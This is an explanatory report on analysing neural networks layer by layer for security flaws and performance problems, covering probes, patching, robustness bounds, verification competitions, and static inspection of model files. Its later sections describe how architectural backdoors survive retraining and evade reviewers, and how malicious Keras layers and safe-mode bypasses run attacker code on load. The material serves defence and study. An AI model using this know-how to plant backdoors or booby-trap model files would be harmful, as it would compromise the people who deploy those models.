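# Layer-by-layer analysis of neural networks for security vulnerabilities and performance problems

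## What is a layer, and what can be measured in one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. It turns an input (an image, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word) in stages called layers. Layer-by-layer analysis examines these stages one at a time instead of looking only at the input and output. Security analysts use it to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a hidden trigger in a downloaded model. Engineers use it to find the layer that makes a model inaccurate, slow or expensive. Both groups use many of the same measurements.

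### How a network computes

A network with L layers is a chain of functions:

f(x) = f_L(f_{L−1}(… f_2(f_1(x)) …))

The input x goes through f_1, the result goes through f_2, and so on. Each function takes a list of numbers (a vector) and returns another. A layer's activations are the numbers it returns for a particular input. Its weights are numbers learned in training that stay the same for every input.

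In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* gives output number j as

out_j = φ(b_j + Σ_k w_kj · in_k)

where the w's are weights, b_j is a constant called the bias, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Without φ there would be no point in stacking layers, because a linear function of a linear function is just another linear function.

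The same textbook builds a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is y if x is 1 and z if x is 0:

```
h1 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h2 = ReLU(−x + z)
output = σ(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2)
```

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here h1 equals 1 only when x and y are both 1, and h2 equals 1 only when x is 0 and z is 1. The output is therefore about 0.993 when the answer should be 1, and about 0.007 when it should be 0. A person picked those weights. Training a network of the same shape gave this instead:

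```
h1 = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h2 = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = σ(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)
```

It works to within 1%, but seeing why takes some effort. Real networks resemble the trained version but have millions or billions of weights.

A convolutional layer, common in image models, uses far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. It slides a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so it can use the same nine weights to detect a pattern wherever it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how Zeiler and Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet and found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

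Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. A layer is then usually a block with two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it takes a weighted average over other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small fully connected network that treats each position separately. Both parts add their result to the token's vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, block ℓ computes

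```
h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})
h_ℓ = h′ + MLP_ℓ(h′)
```

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so an analyst can split it into one contribution per component. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons (individual units) as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have contributed to the same vector. This is one reason to expect that a single number in the stream will rarely have a single meaning.

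### What there is to measure

Another example in the textbook is a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, the hidden layer has 512 units, and the output layer has 10. The table lists what an analyst could measure in the hidden layer.

| Quantity | What it is | In the 512-unit layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | the layer's type, size and connections | fully connected, 784 inputs, 512 outputs |
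| Weights | the numbers fixed by training | 401,920, including biases |
| Activations | the layer's output for one input | 512 per image |
| Gradients | how fast the error changes as each weight changes | 401,920 per image |
| Running time | how long the layer takes | about 401,000 multiplications per image; the seconds depend on the machine |
| Memory | space for weights and intermediate results | about 1.6 MB for the weights, at four bytes each |

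The output layer has only 5,130 weights, so nearly 99% of this two-layer network's weights are in the other layer. Totals for a whole model don't show that kind of imbalance.

Structure and weights are stored in the model's file. Activations and gradients exist only when the network runs, and computing gradients also requires a final number to differentiate, usually the error on an example with a known answer. By the chain rule, a weight's gradient includes the derivatives of every later layer, multiplied together, so an odd gradient in layer 3 may come from a fault in layer 20.

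### Reading a layer

Statistics such as the average activation, the spread, and the share of zeros take the least compute of any way to measure a layer. For instance, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input in a large test set contributes nothing on that set.

A probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains on one layer's activations without changing the network. To look for verb tense, the analyst would collect the layer's activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new sentences. Most probes are linear, which means they compute W·h + b from the activations h and turn the result into a prediction. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers, and that probes could expose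 problems that the usual error figures did not show. A high score needs a baseline because a flexible classifier can fit almost anything. According to Barez and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels.

The logit lens needs no extra training. A language model ends with a matrix, W_U, that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The analyst applies W_U to a middle layer's vector to see which tokens score highest. For example, if a twelve-layer model receives the sequence A B C A B, where C is the natural continuation, C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first only at the last layer. The method gives only a rough picture. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains it to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks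 highest at layer 10. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain lens works badly on some models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M, and adds a learned correction for each layer.

Sparse autoencoders deal with the crowding. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network with an encoder that turns the activations h into a longer vector z, most of it zeros, and a decoder D that rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

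‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second grows when many entries of z are active. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will represent one recognisable thing, which they label by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most. In practice, features can duplicate or absorb one another, and the reconstruction loses some information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, where 1 means the same direction.

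### Disturbing and removing

Disturbing a layer means changing its numbers slightly and watching the output. In the hand-built network, when x and y are 1 and z is 0, h1 is 1 and the output is 0.993. Subtracting 0.4 from h1 lowers the output to 0.73, which still rounds to the right answer of 1, but subtracting 0.6 lowers it to 0.27, which rounds to 0.

Lowering precision also disturbs the network. When all eleven weights of the trained version are rounded to whole numbers, it still gives the right answer for all eight possible inputs, though the worst error grows from 1% to about 5%. When they are rounded to multiples of five, it gives the wrong answer for exactly one input (x = 1, y = 0, z = 1).

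Ablation removes a component's contribution entirely. With h1 set to zero, the hand-built network fails only when x and y are both 1, which is good evidence about what h1 does. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and in a large network the component may never have output zero during training. Some analysts therefore substitute the component's average output over many inputs.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Suppose we run the small network on x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 and save h1. If we then run it on x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 with the saved h1 put in, the output rises from 0.007 to 0.993. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example for a language model. The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with that MLP's output replaced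 by the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that MLP helps carry information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers help carry that information. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so patching does not detect components that handle only those shared features, whereas zeroing would also affect them.

Copying activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, but restoring one component has no effect if the behaviour needs two at once. Copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the activations are necessary, but breaking one component has no effect if another can produce the behaviour without it. Transformers do contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up about 70% of the lost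 effect, so a simple ablation would have shown less than a third of the original component's importance. A single ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unused. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric, and of how to corrupt the input, can also change the conclusion.

### Information that is present but unused

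A probe can succeed even when the model does not rely on what the probe found. If we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(y), to the small network and give it an output weight of zero, a probe will recover y from h3 perfectly, but deleting h3 will not change the network's output.

Trained networks behave this way too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on ordinary examples (guessing would give 50%). Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the same network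 design fell to about 61%.

A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a twelve-layer image transformer that counts black shapes. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at recovering the count from the image patches containing shapes, yet swapping those patches' activations between images flipped the answer. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations left the answer unchanged. This is one small model on artificial images, but the demonstration is very clear.

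Tiwari and colleagues tested a much larger model, instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split an existing truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. On held-out data, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of the differences. Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so removing the features did not make the model honest.

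An alarm that flags suspicious inputs needs only information that it can read reliably, whether or not the model uses it. But someone repairing the model by editing a layer needs to know what causes the behaviour, and a probe is only a first step towards finding that out.

### Access, flaws and assumptions

All of these operations require the model itself. Black-box testing only sends inputs and observes outputs, so it can miss behaviour that no test input triggers. White-box analysis uses weights, activations or gradients. Static analysis examines the file, structure or weights without running the model, which is useful when running it might be dangerous. White-box access allows more measurements, but controlled studies disagree on whether it finds more flaws.

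In this report, a security vulnerability is a weakness that someone can deliberately exploit. A classifier that sometimes misreads a stop sign has an accuracy problem, but if an attacker can cause the error at will with a sticker, it has a vulnerability. The term also covers malicious code in a model file, backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), safety training that is easy to remove, and leakage of training data.

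"Performance" can mean the quality of a network's output, such as its accuracy, or the time and memory needed to produce that output. Deleting a layer usually saves time and memory but may ruin the quality, so a claim that a change "improves performance" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

Any security finding also rests on assumptions about the attacker and the defender:

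- Who made the model? A defender who trained it has the data and the training records. If it came from a stranger, the maker may be the attacker, and everything in the file is suspect.
- Who holds the weights? An attacker who has them can compute gradients and design inputs against them, or retrain the model to drop its safeguards. One who has only a web service must work from its answers, and a defender in that position cannot do white-box analysis either.
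- What does the analyst have as a clean reference? It might be a trusted earlier version, or a set of ordinary inputs known to contain no trigger. Without one it is hard to say what counts as abnormal, and even a good reference can mislead. Barez and colleagues note that sparse-feature comparisons of a model before and after further training sometimes report "new" features that the original already had in a slightly different form.

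## How does a small change to the input grow from layer to layer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a set of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images almost unreadable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

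The direction of a change to the input matters more than its size, because changes in most directions hardly affect the output, while changes in a few directions grow from layer to layer until they determine the label.

### A bound for each layer

The Lipschitz constant of layer k is the smallest number L_k for which

‖f_k(x + r) − f_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k · ‖r‖

holds for every input x and every change r, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If L_k is 3, a change can come out of the layer at most three times as long as it went in.

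For a weight matrix, this constant is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm: the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. A convolution is a linear map too, and Szegedy and colleagues computed its norm with a Fourier transform. ReLU never pushes two inputs further apart, and neither does max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), so the norm of the weights bounds the whole layer. For AlexNet, this static analysis gave the following upper bounds:

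| Layer | Upper bound on L_k |
| --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

Even the first layer can nearly triple a change. The bounds also multiply: if one layer stretches a change by at most 2.75 and the next by at most 10, the pair stretches it by at most 27.5. All eight together come to about 793,000, leaving out AlexNet's normalization layers. (Rounding errors obey the same rule, because they also pass through every later layer.)

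A bound like this can guarantee that small enough changes to the input won't alter the label. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin m in the network's scores, and L is the bound for the whole network. A change r can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 · L · ‖r‖, so no change shorter than m / (√2 · L) can alter the label. With a margin of 10 and L = 793,000, that safe distance is about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step (1/255) exceeds it more than 400 times over, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

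AlexNet may be less sensitive than the number suggests. Szegedy and colleagues point out that these are upper bounds, so a small one rules out adversarial examples but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. One reason the bound can be too high is that a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two together return the original input, so the true constant is 1.

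Modern components complicate the calculation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the rules for them. A residual block adds the output of its inner layers to its input, so its constant is at most 1 + L, where L is the constant of those inner layers. Even if L is only 0.1, 48 such blocks give a bound of about 97. Standard attention has no finite constant over unrestricted inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. An analyst can bound it only after limiting the inputs to some region. For a transformer, multiplying constants computed from the weights alone may therefore not give a useful bound.

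### Ranges instead of lengths

Another approach starts from a particular input and tracks the range of values that each unit can take. Here is a network small enough to do by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The input is (0.6, 0.2), which gives y = −0.4. Suppose an attacker can change each of the two values by up to 0.1, and we want to know whether y stays negative for every such change.

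Interval propagation calculates the smallest and largest possible values in each layer and uses them to calculate the range for the next. If x1 lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3], then h1 lies in [0.2, 0.6] and h2 in [0.6, 1.0]. Subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1, and the smallest h2 from the largest h1, gives y in [−0.8, 0.0]. The check fails because it requires y to be negative and this interval includes 0.

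In fact, y never gets above −0.2. For y to reach 0.0, h1 and h2 would both have to be 0.6, but h1 = 0.6 requires x1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.6 requires x1 = 0.5. The calculation misses this conflict because it replaces h1 and h2 with separate intervals, which don't record that both depend on x1. The error tends to get worse with depth, since every layer mixes units that share inputs.

Linear bounds keep that fact. Instead of a pair of numbers, the analyst stores a formula for each unit in terms of the inputs. Both ReLUs receive positive values throughout this region, so they change nothing, and

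y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2

With x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, y lies in [−0.6, −0.2], which is the exact range.

The product of spectral norms also gives a good bound here. The first layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and stretches every vector by exactly √2. The second layer, (1, −1), also has norm √2. The product is 2, and since y = −2·x2 near this input, the true constant is also 2. Moving both inputs by 0.1 is a change of length 0.141, so y can move by at most 0.283, which gives the range [−0.68, −0.12]. This range is slightly too wide because the bound replaces the square of allowed inputs with the circle around it, but it still proves that y stays negative, which interval propagation could not do.

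### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds were exact because neither ReLU could switch between passing its input and returning zero. If the attacker can move each input by 0.3, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.2 to 1.0 and h1 can switch. No single linear formula describes it any more, but two straight lines can enclose it. Writing z for x1 − x2,

```
a·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  (z + 0.2) / 1.2        for any a from 0 to 1
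```

The upper line gives y ≤ 0.3. The lower line gives y ≥ −1.4 with slope a = 0 and y ≥ −1.0 with a = 1, so verification software (a verifier) can search for the slope that gives the tightest lower bound. The true range is [−1.0, 0.2].

Suppose y must never exceed 0.25. This is true, but a bound of 0.3 can't prove it. We can prove it by splitting the problem into two linear cases. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = −2·x2, which is at most 0.2. If x1 − x2 is below 0, then h1 = 0 and y = −x1 − x2, which is at most −0.2. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so it always holds.

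| Method | Inputs may move by 0.1 | Inputs may move by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | −0.8 to 0.0 | −1.4 to 0.8 |
| Spectral-norm product | −0.68 to −0.12 | −1.25 to 0.45 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.6 to −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.3 |
| Linear bounds with case splitting | −0.6 to −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.2 |
| True range | −0.6 to −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.2 |

To get −1.0 as the lower bound in the second case, the verifier has to use the condition that defines the case. Without that condition, the formula −x1 − x2 falls to −1.4 at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.5, which is outside the case because x1 − x2 is positive there.

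With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, too many to list for a real network. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds and stop if these decide whether the property holds. Otherwise, they split one undecided ReLU into its two cases and repeat on each. Many verifiers first try to break the property with an attack, because a successful attack makes the proof attempt unnecessary. A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the error, and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed region.

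### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests which verification problems these methods can solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a region of inputs, a property required of the outputs, and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the networks in the competition ranged from roughly 100 to 138 million parameters.

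The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds, tuned slopes and case splitting in the way described above, and runs them on a graphics processor. Its results varied a good deal between problem sets:

| Problem set | Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
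| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 0.1 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks trained to be provable | seven-layer convolutional | 27 | 11 | 22 |

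The collision-avoidance problems show how much the field has improved. When researchers first posed them, some took days to solve, and attempts at others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem on VGG-16, partly because some of them let only a single pixel change, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with under 80,000 parameters. Those transformers had two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on ordinary images. Proofs about the sentence filters don't cover the language model that converts each sentence to numbers, because the filters are two-layer classifiers that receive only its output.

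Case splitting seems to matter much more for finding proofs than for finding counterexamples. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately used only a PGD attack followed by linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. An engineer who only wants to know whether a model is easy to break may therefore get most of the answer from an attack.

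Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. That could be an advance, but the designers of that set had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false "safe" would be hard to catch. ACT also made ten errors elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. AI has also made these tools easier to build. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, and it settled 3,108 problems.

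Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, one of the networks in the last row of the table labels 57% of test images correctly. Verification shows that 35% of all test images are labelled correctly and keep that label under any change of up to 8/255 per colour value. For most image problems, each proof also covers only one image and small changes to it, so every new image needs its own proof.

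### Small weights, large instability

By the product rule, a plain chain of linear layers and ReLUs is stable if no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1, because a product of numbers no greater than 1 is no greater than 1. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, November 2026) proves that checking each weight matrix this way can fail badly when the network contains normalization layers, as most deep networks do.

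Their main example is batch normalization. Write a batch of inputs as a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature. The layer multiplies X by its weights W and then divides each column of the result by that column's length, which keeps the numbers at a steady scale. (The usual version also subtracts each column's average, and the proof extends to it.) The theorem covers networks of every depth m and every width k of at least 2. For each, there are weights that are pure rotations, with norm exactly 1, such that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at least

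C · e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive numbers that do not depend on the depth. The activation function plays no part in this, since the proof already works without one.

The division causes the problem. Suppose that after the multiplication, one feature's column is (0.01, 0) for one batch and (0, 0.01) for another, a difference of about 0.014. Dividing each column by its length gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ by 1.41. The layer has magnified the difference 100 times, although its weights did not increase it. The product rule still holds, but the layer's Lipschitz constant is large because it includes the division, and checking only the weight matrix misses this. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that a related kind of normalization could have a large constant, but their table covers only the layers with weights.

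The proof shows how to keep the magnification going through many layers:

1. Start with a batch X whose columns point in almost the same direction. Make a copy Y in which the small remaining difference in direction is exactly zero. The distance between X and Y is √ε, where ε can be as small as we like.
2. At each layer, choose a rotation after which normalization spreads the columns of X out more evenly. The proof shows that some rotation always improves the spread by at least a fixed factor, until the columns are close to perpendicular.
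3. Apply the same layers to Y. Rotating and rescaling columns can't create a direction that isn't there, so Y stays flat.
4. After m layers, X is well spread and Y is not, so the distance between them is at least some constant. Since each layer contributes a fixed factor, ε can shrink exponentially as m grows, and the ratio of final to initial distance grows exponentially.

Soleymani and colleagues also show that, with a simple classifier on top of the network, an exponentially small change to an input can flip its label, even if the network had classified the original input by a comfortable margin.

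It is less clear how much this matters for real models. The theorem relies on weights chosen to produce the effect, and training might never find such weights. In the paper's simulation, the distance between specially built pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs even the 95th percentile of the distance stayed almost flat. The theorem also treats a whole batch as the input, whereas a deployed network usually divides by averages stored during training. Normalization is then a fixed rescaling that an analyst can fold into the weights before computing the norm.

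They did test one prediction on a trained network, a 56-layer image classifier with batch normalization. Treating an image as a matrix, they compared noise that adds new directions to the matrix with noise of equal energy that only rescales the existing directions. The first kind did much more damage, as the theory predicts. But the two kinds also differ in texture, which could affect an image classifier with or without normalization. I think the theorem is a strong reason not to certify a network from its weight norms, but only weak evidence about how often trained networks are this fragile.

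### Which layers are most sensitive?

Bounds cover the worst case. An analyst can see what an actual attack does by running a clean image and its adversarial copy through the network and comparing the activations at each layer.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues compared how adversarial changes and random noise affect each layer of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. They drew five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found adversarial examples for 48% of them. They also made copies with random noise that had the same average and spread as the adversarial changes. At every convolutional layer, they used gradients to draw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the result, then measured how similar it was to the clean image's heatmap. Adversarial changes altered the heatmaps more than random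 noise did, and deeper layers were generally affected more. The first layers of blocks 4 and 5 were the most affected.

The study also counted how many layers each attack "compromised", meaning that the layer's heatmap moved further than the median for random noise. These counts deserve less weight, because random noise itself compromises a layer about half the time by that definition. Some adversarial examples fooled the network without compromising any layer, which suggests that the heatmaps don't capture everything that goes wrong.

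*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a more direct measure, dividing the change in a layer's activations by the size of the clean activations. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the layer amplifies the attack, although the paper interprets it that way. In the hand-worked network, moving x2 from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the hidden layer by 16% of its size and the output by 50%, but both layers stretch the change by the same factor, √2. The output's score is higher because the subtraction leaves a small clean output to divide by. A layer's score also includes the effects of earlier layers.

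Repairing layers gives different results from measuring them. The closest successor to the VGG-16 work, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), neutralised the effect of an attack in chosen layers of a vision transformer and measured how much accuracy returned. Treating the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while treating only the last few left it near zero. *DeepProv* (2025) reports a similar pattern in several models. Repairing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 percentage points on average, roughly 85% of the gain from repairing all layers, and early layers usually gave the largest gains.

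These results are compatible with the VGG-16 finding. An attack's effect starts small and grows, so it is easiest to see in late layers and easiest to stop in early ones. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found the same growth with a single pattern that fools a model on many images. The entropy of the activations (a measure of how uncertain the network is at that point) was close to its clean-image value in shallow layers and fell further below it in deeper layers. A detector might therefore work better on late layers and a repair on early ones, though early repairs have a built-in advantage because every later layer then receives cleaner inputs.

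Most of the errors usually come from layers before the final classifier. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), a PGD attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, to 0%. The analysis traced 93% of the errors to the layers that extract features from the image, and the rest to the final classifier.

A ranking of layers by sensitivity to one kind of disturbance may not hold for another. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) studied faults that occur while a network is running, rather than attacks on its input. The most sensitive part was the first convolutional layer in ResNet18, the final classifier layer in VGG16, and a group of middle layers in MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Protecting the same layer in all three networks would therefore leave the most sensitive part of at least two unprotected.

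## What can be found in a model's files without running it?

A downloaded model usually consists of a description of its layers, a record of how they connect, and the weights. Static analysis examines all three before any input goes through the network. It starts with the layer descriptions because some layers contain ordinary program code, which can attack the computer that opens the file.

### Layers that contain program code

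Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, has a layer type called Lambda that turns any Python function into a layer. For a standard layer such as a convolution, a saved file needs only the layer's type, settings and weights, because Keras already has the code. Keras doesn't have the code for a developer's own function, so it saves the function as bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python executes. Keras' *Lambda layer* documentation calls this "potentially unsafe".

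When someone loads the file, Keras rebuilds the function and may call it straight away, for example to work out the size of the layer's output. The function doesn't have to do mathematics; it can delete files or send them over the network, with all the permissions of the program that loaded the model. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it. Google did not consider this a vulnerability, since the documentation already equated using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. CERT/CC published the warning anyway, because many people who download models don't know that using one can mean running untrusted code.

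Safe mode is meant to stop this. When it is on, Keras reports an error instead of rebuilding a Lambda function. It has been on by default in the main loading function since version 2.13, but only for the newest file format. Keras did not check older .h5 files for unsafe code, whatever the setting, according to *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv*, an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software.

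Two flaws disclosed in 2026 bypassed safe mode in other ways. Safe mode can be on, off, or not set. In the first flaw, CVE-2026-12481, Keras treated "not set" as "off" when it should have refused to proceed, according to *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Safe mode is normally unset when a program rebuilds a single layer or copies a model without going through the main loading function, so a developer could run an attacker's code without switching the protection off. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* advises developers to turn safe mode on explicitly around every such call, using `SafeModeScope(True)`, and to load models only from sources they trust. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists fixes in Keras 3.12.3 and 3.15.0.

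The second flaw, CVE-2026-1462, involved TFSMLayer, a layer that wraps a separate model saved by the TensorFlow library. The Keras file gives the path to that model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that Keras loaded the model without checking it, even with safe mode on, and that an attacker's code could then run when the model made a prediction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) lists 3.13.2 as the first fixed version.

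Upgrading to the nearest version that fixes one flaw can leave the other in place. Version 3.13.2 still has the Lambda flaw, and 3.12.3 is listed as having the TFSMLayer flaw. Version 3.15.0 fixes both. It is unclear whether 3.15.0 also fixes a similar flaw in TorchModuleWrapper, a layer that wraps models from the PyTorch library, because OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) describes that version as vulnerable but also lists it as the fix. Turning safe mode on explicitly is a sensible precaution in any version.

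A .keras file is a zip archive that includes a plain-text list of layers, so a short script can search it for Lambda, TFSMLayer and TorchModuleWrapper without loading the model. Finding none of them doesn't prove the file is safe. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* describes an attack that passed malicious settings to Keras' own built-in modules and could overwrite files even with safe mode on. A model from a doubtful source should first be loaded on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

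### Branches that don't belong

A model can also contain a backdoor built entirely from standard operations. Its computational graph lists every operation and shows which results feed into which others. An architectural backdoor is an extra path in that graph that has little or no effect on ordinary inputs but takes over the output when a trigger appears:

```
Intended:   image → convolutions → classifier → scores

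Exported:   image → convolutions → classifier → add → scores
            image → pattern detector ───────────↗
```

Such a path can work with almost any weights, so retraining doesn't remove it. Langford and colleagues reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean images, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey of these attacks by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025). The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

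To find an extra path, the analyst converts the intended architecture and the suspect model to the same format, often ONNX, which represents models from different libraries as graphs of standard operations. A program then matches the two graphs and lists the parts that appear only in the suspect model. Gates, shortcuts from the input to the output, and custom operations deserve the most attention.

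This comparison requires a trusted description of what the graph should look like. For a well-known design such as ResNet18, the analyst can build one from published code. For an unusual model, the only description may come from the person who uploaded it. The comparison must also use the file that will be deployed. ImpNet, an attack covered in the survey, inserts its branch during compilation, when software translates the model for a particular device. The branch therefore doesn't appear in the original source code.

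Legitimate software also changes a model's graph. For example, an exporter may merge a normalization layer into the convolution before it. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are suspicious, but in a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. An attacker can make detection harder by spreading the trigger's logic over several layers, so that each piece looks normal.

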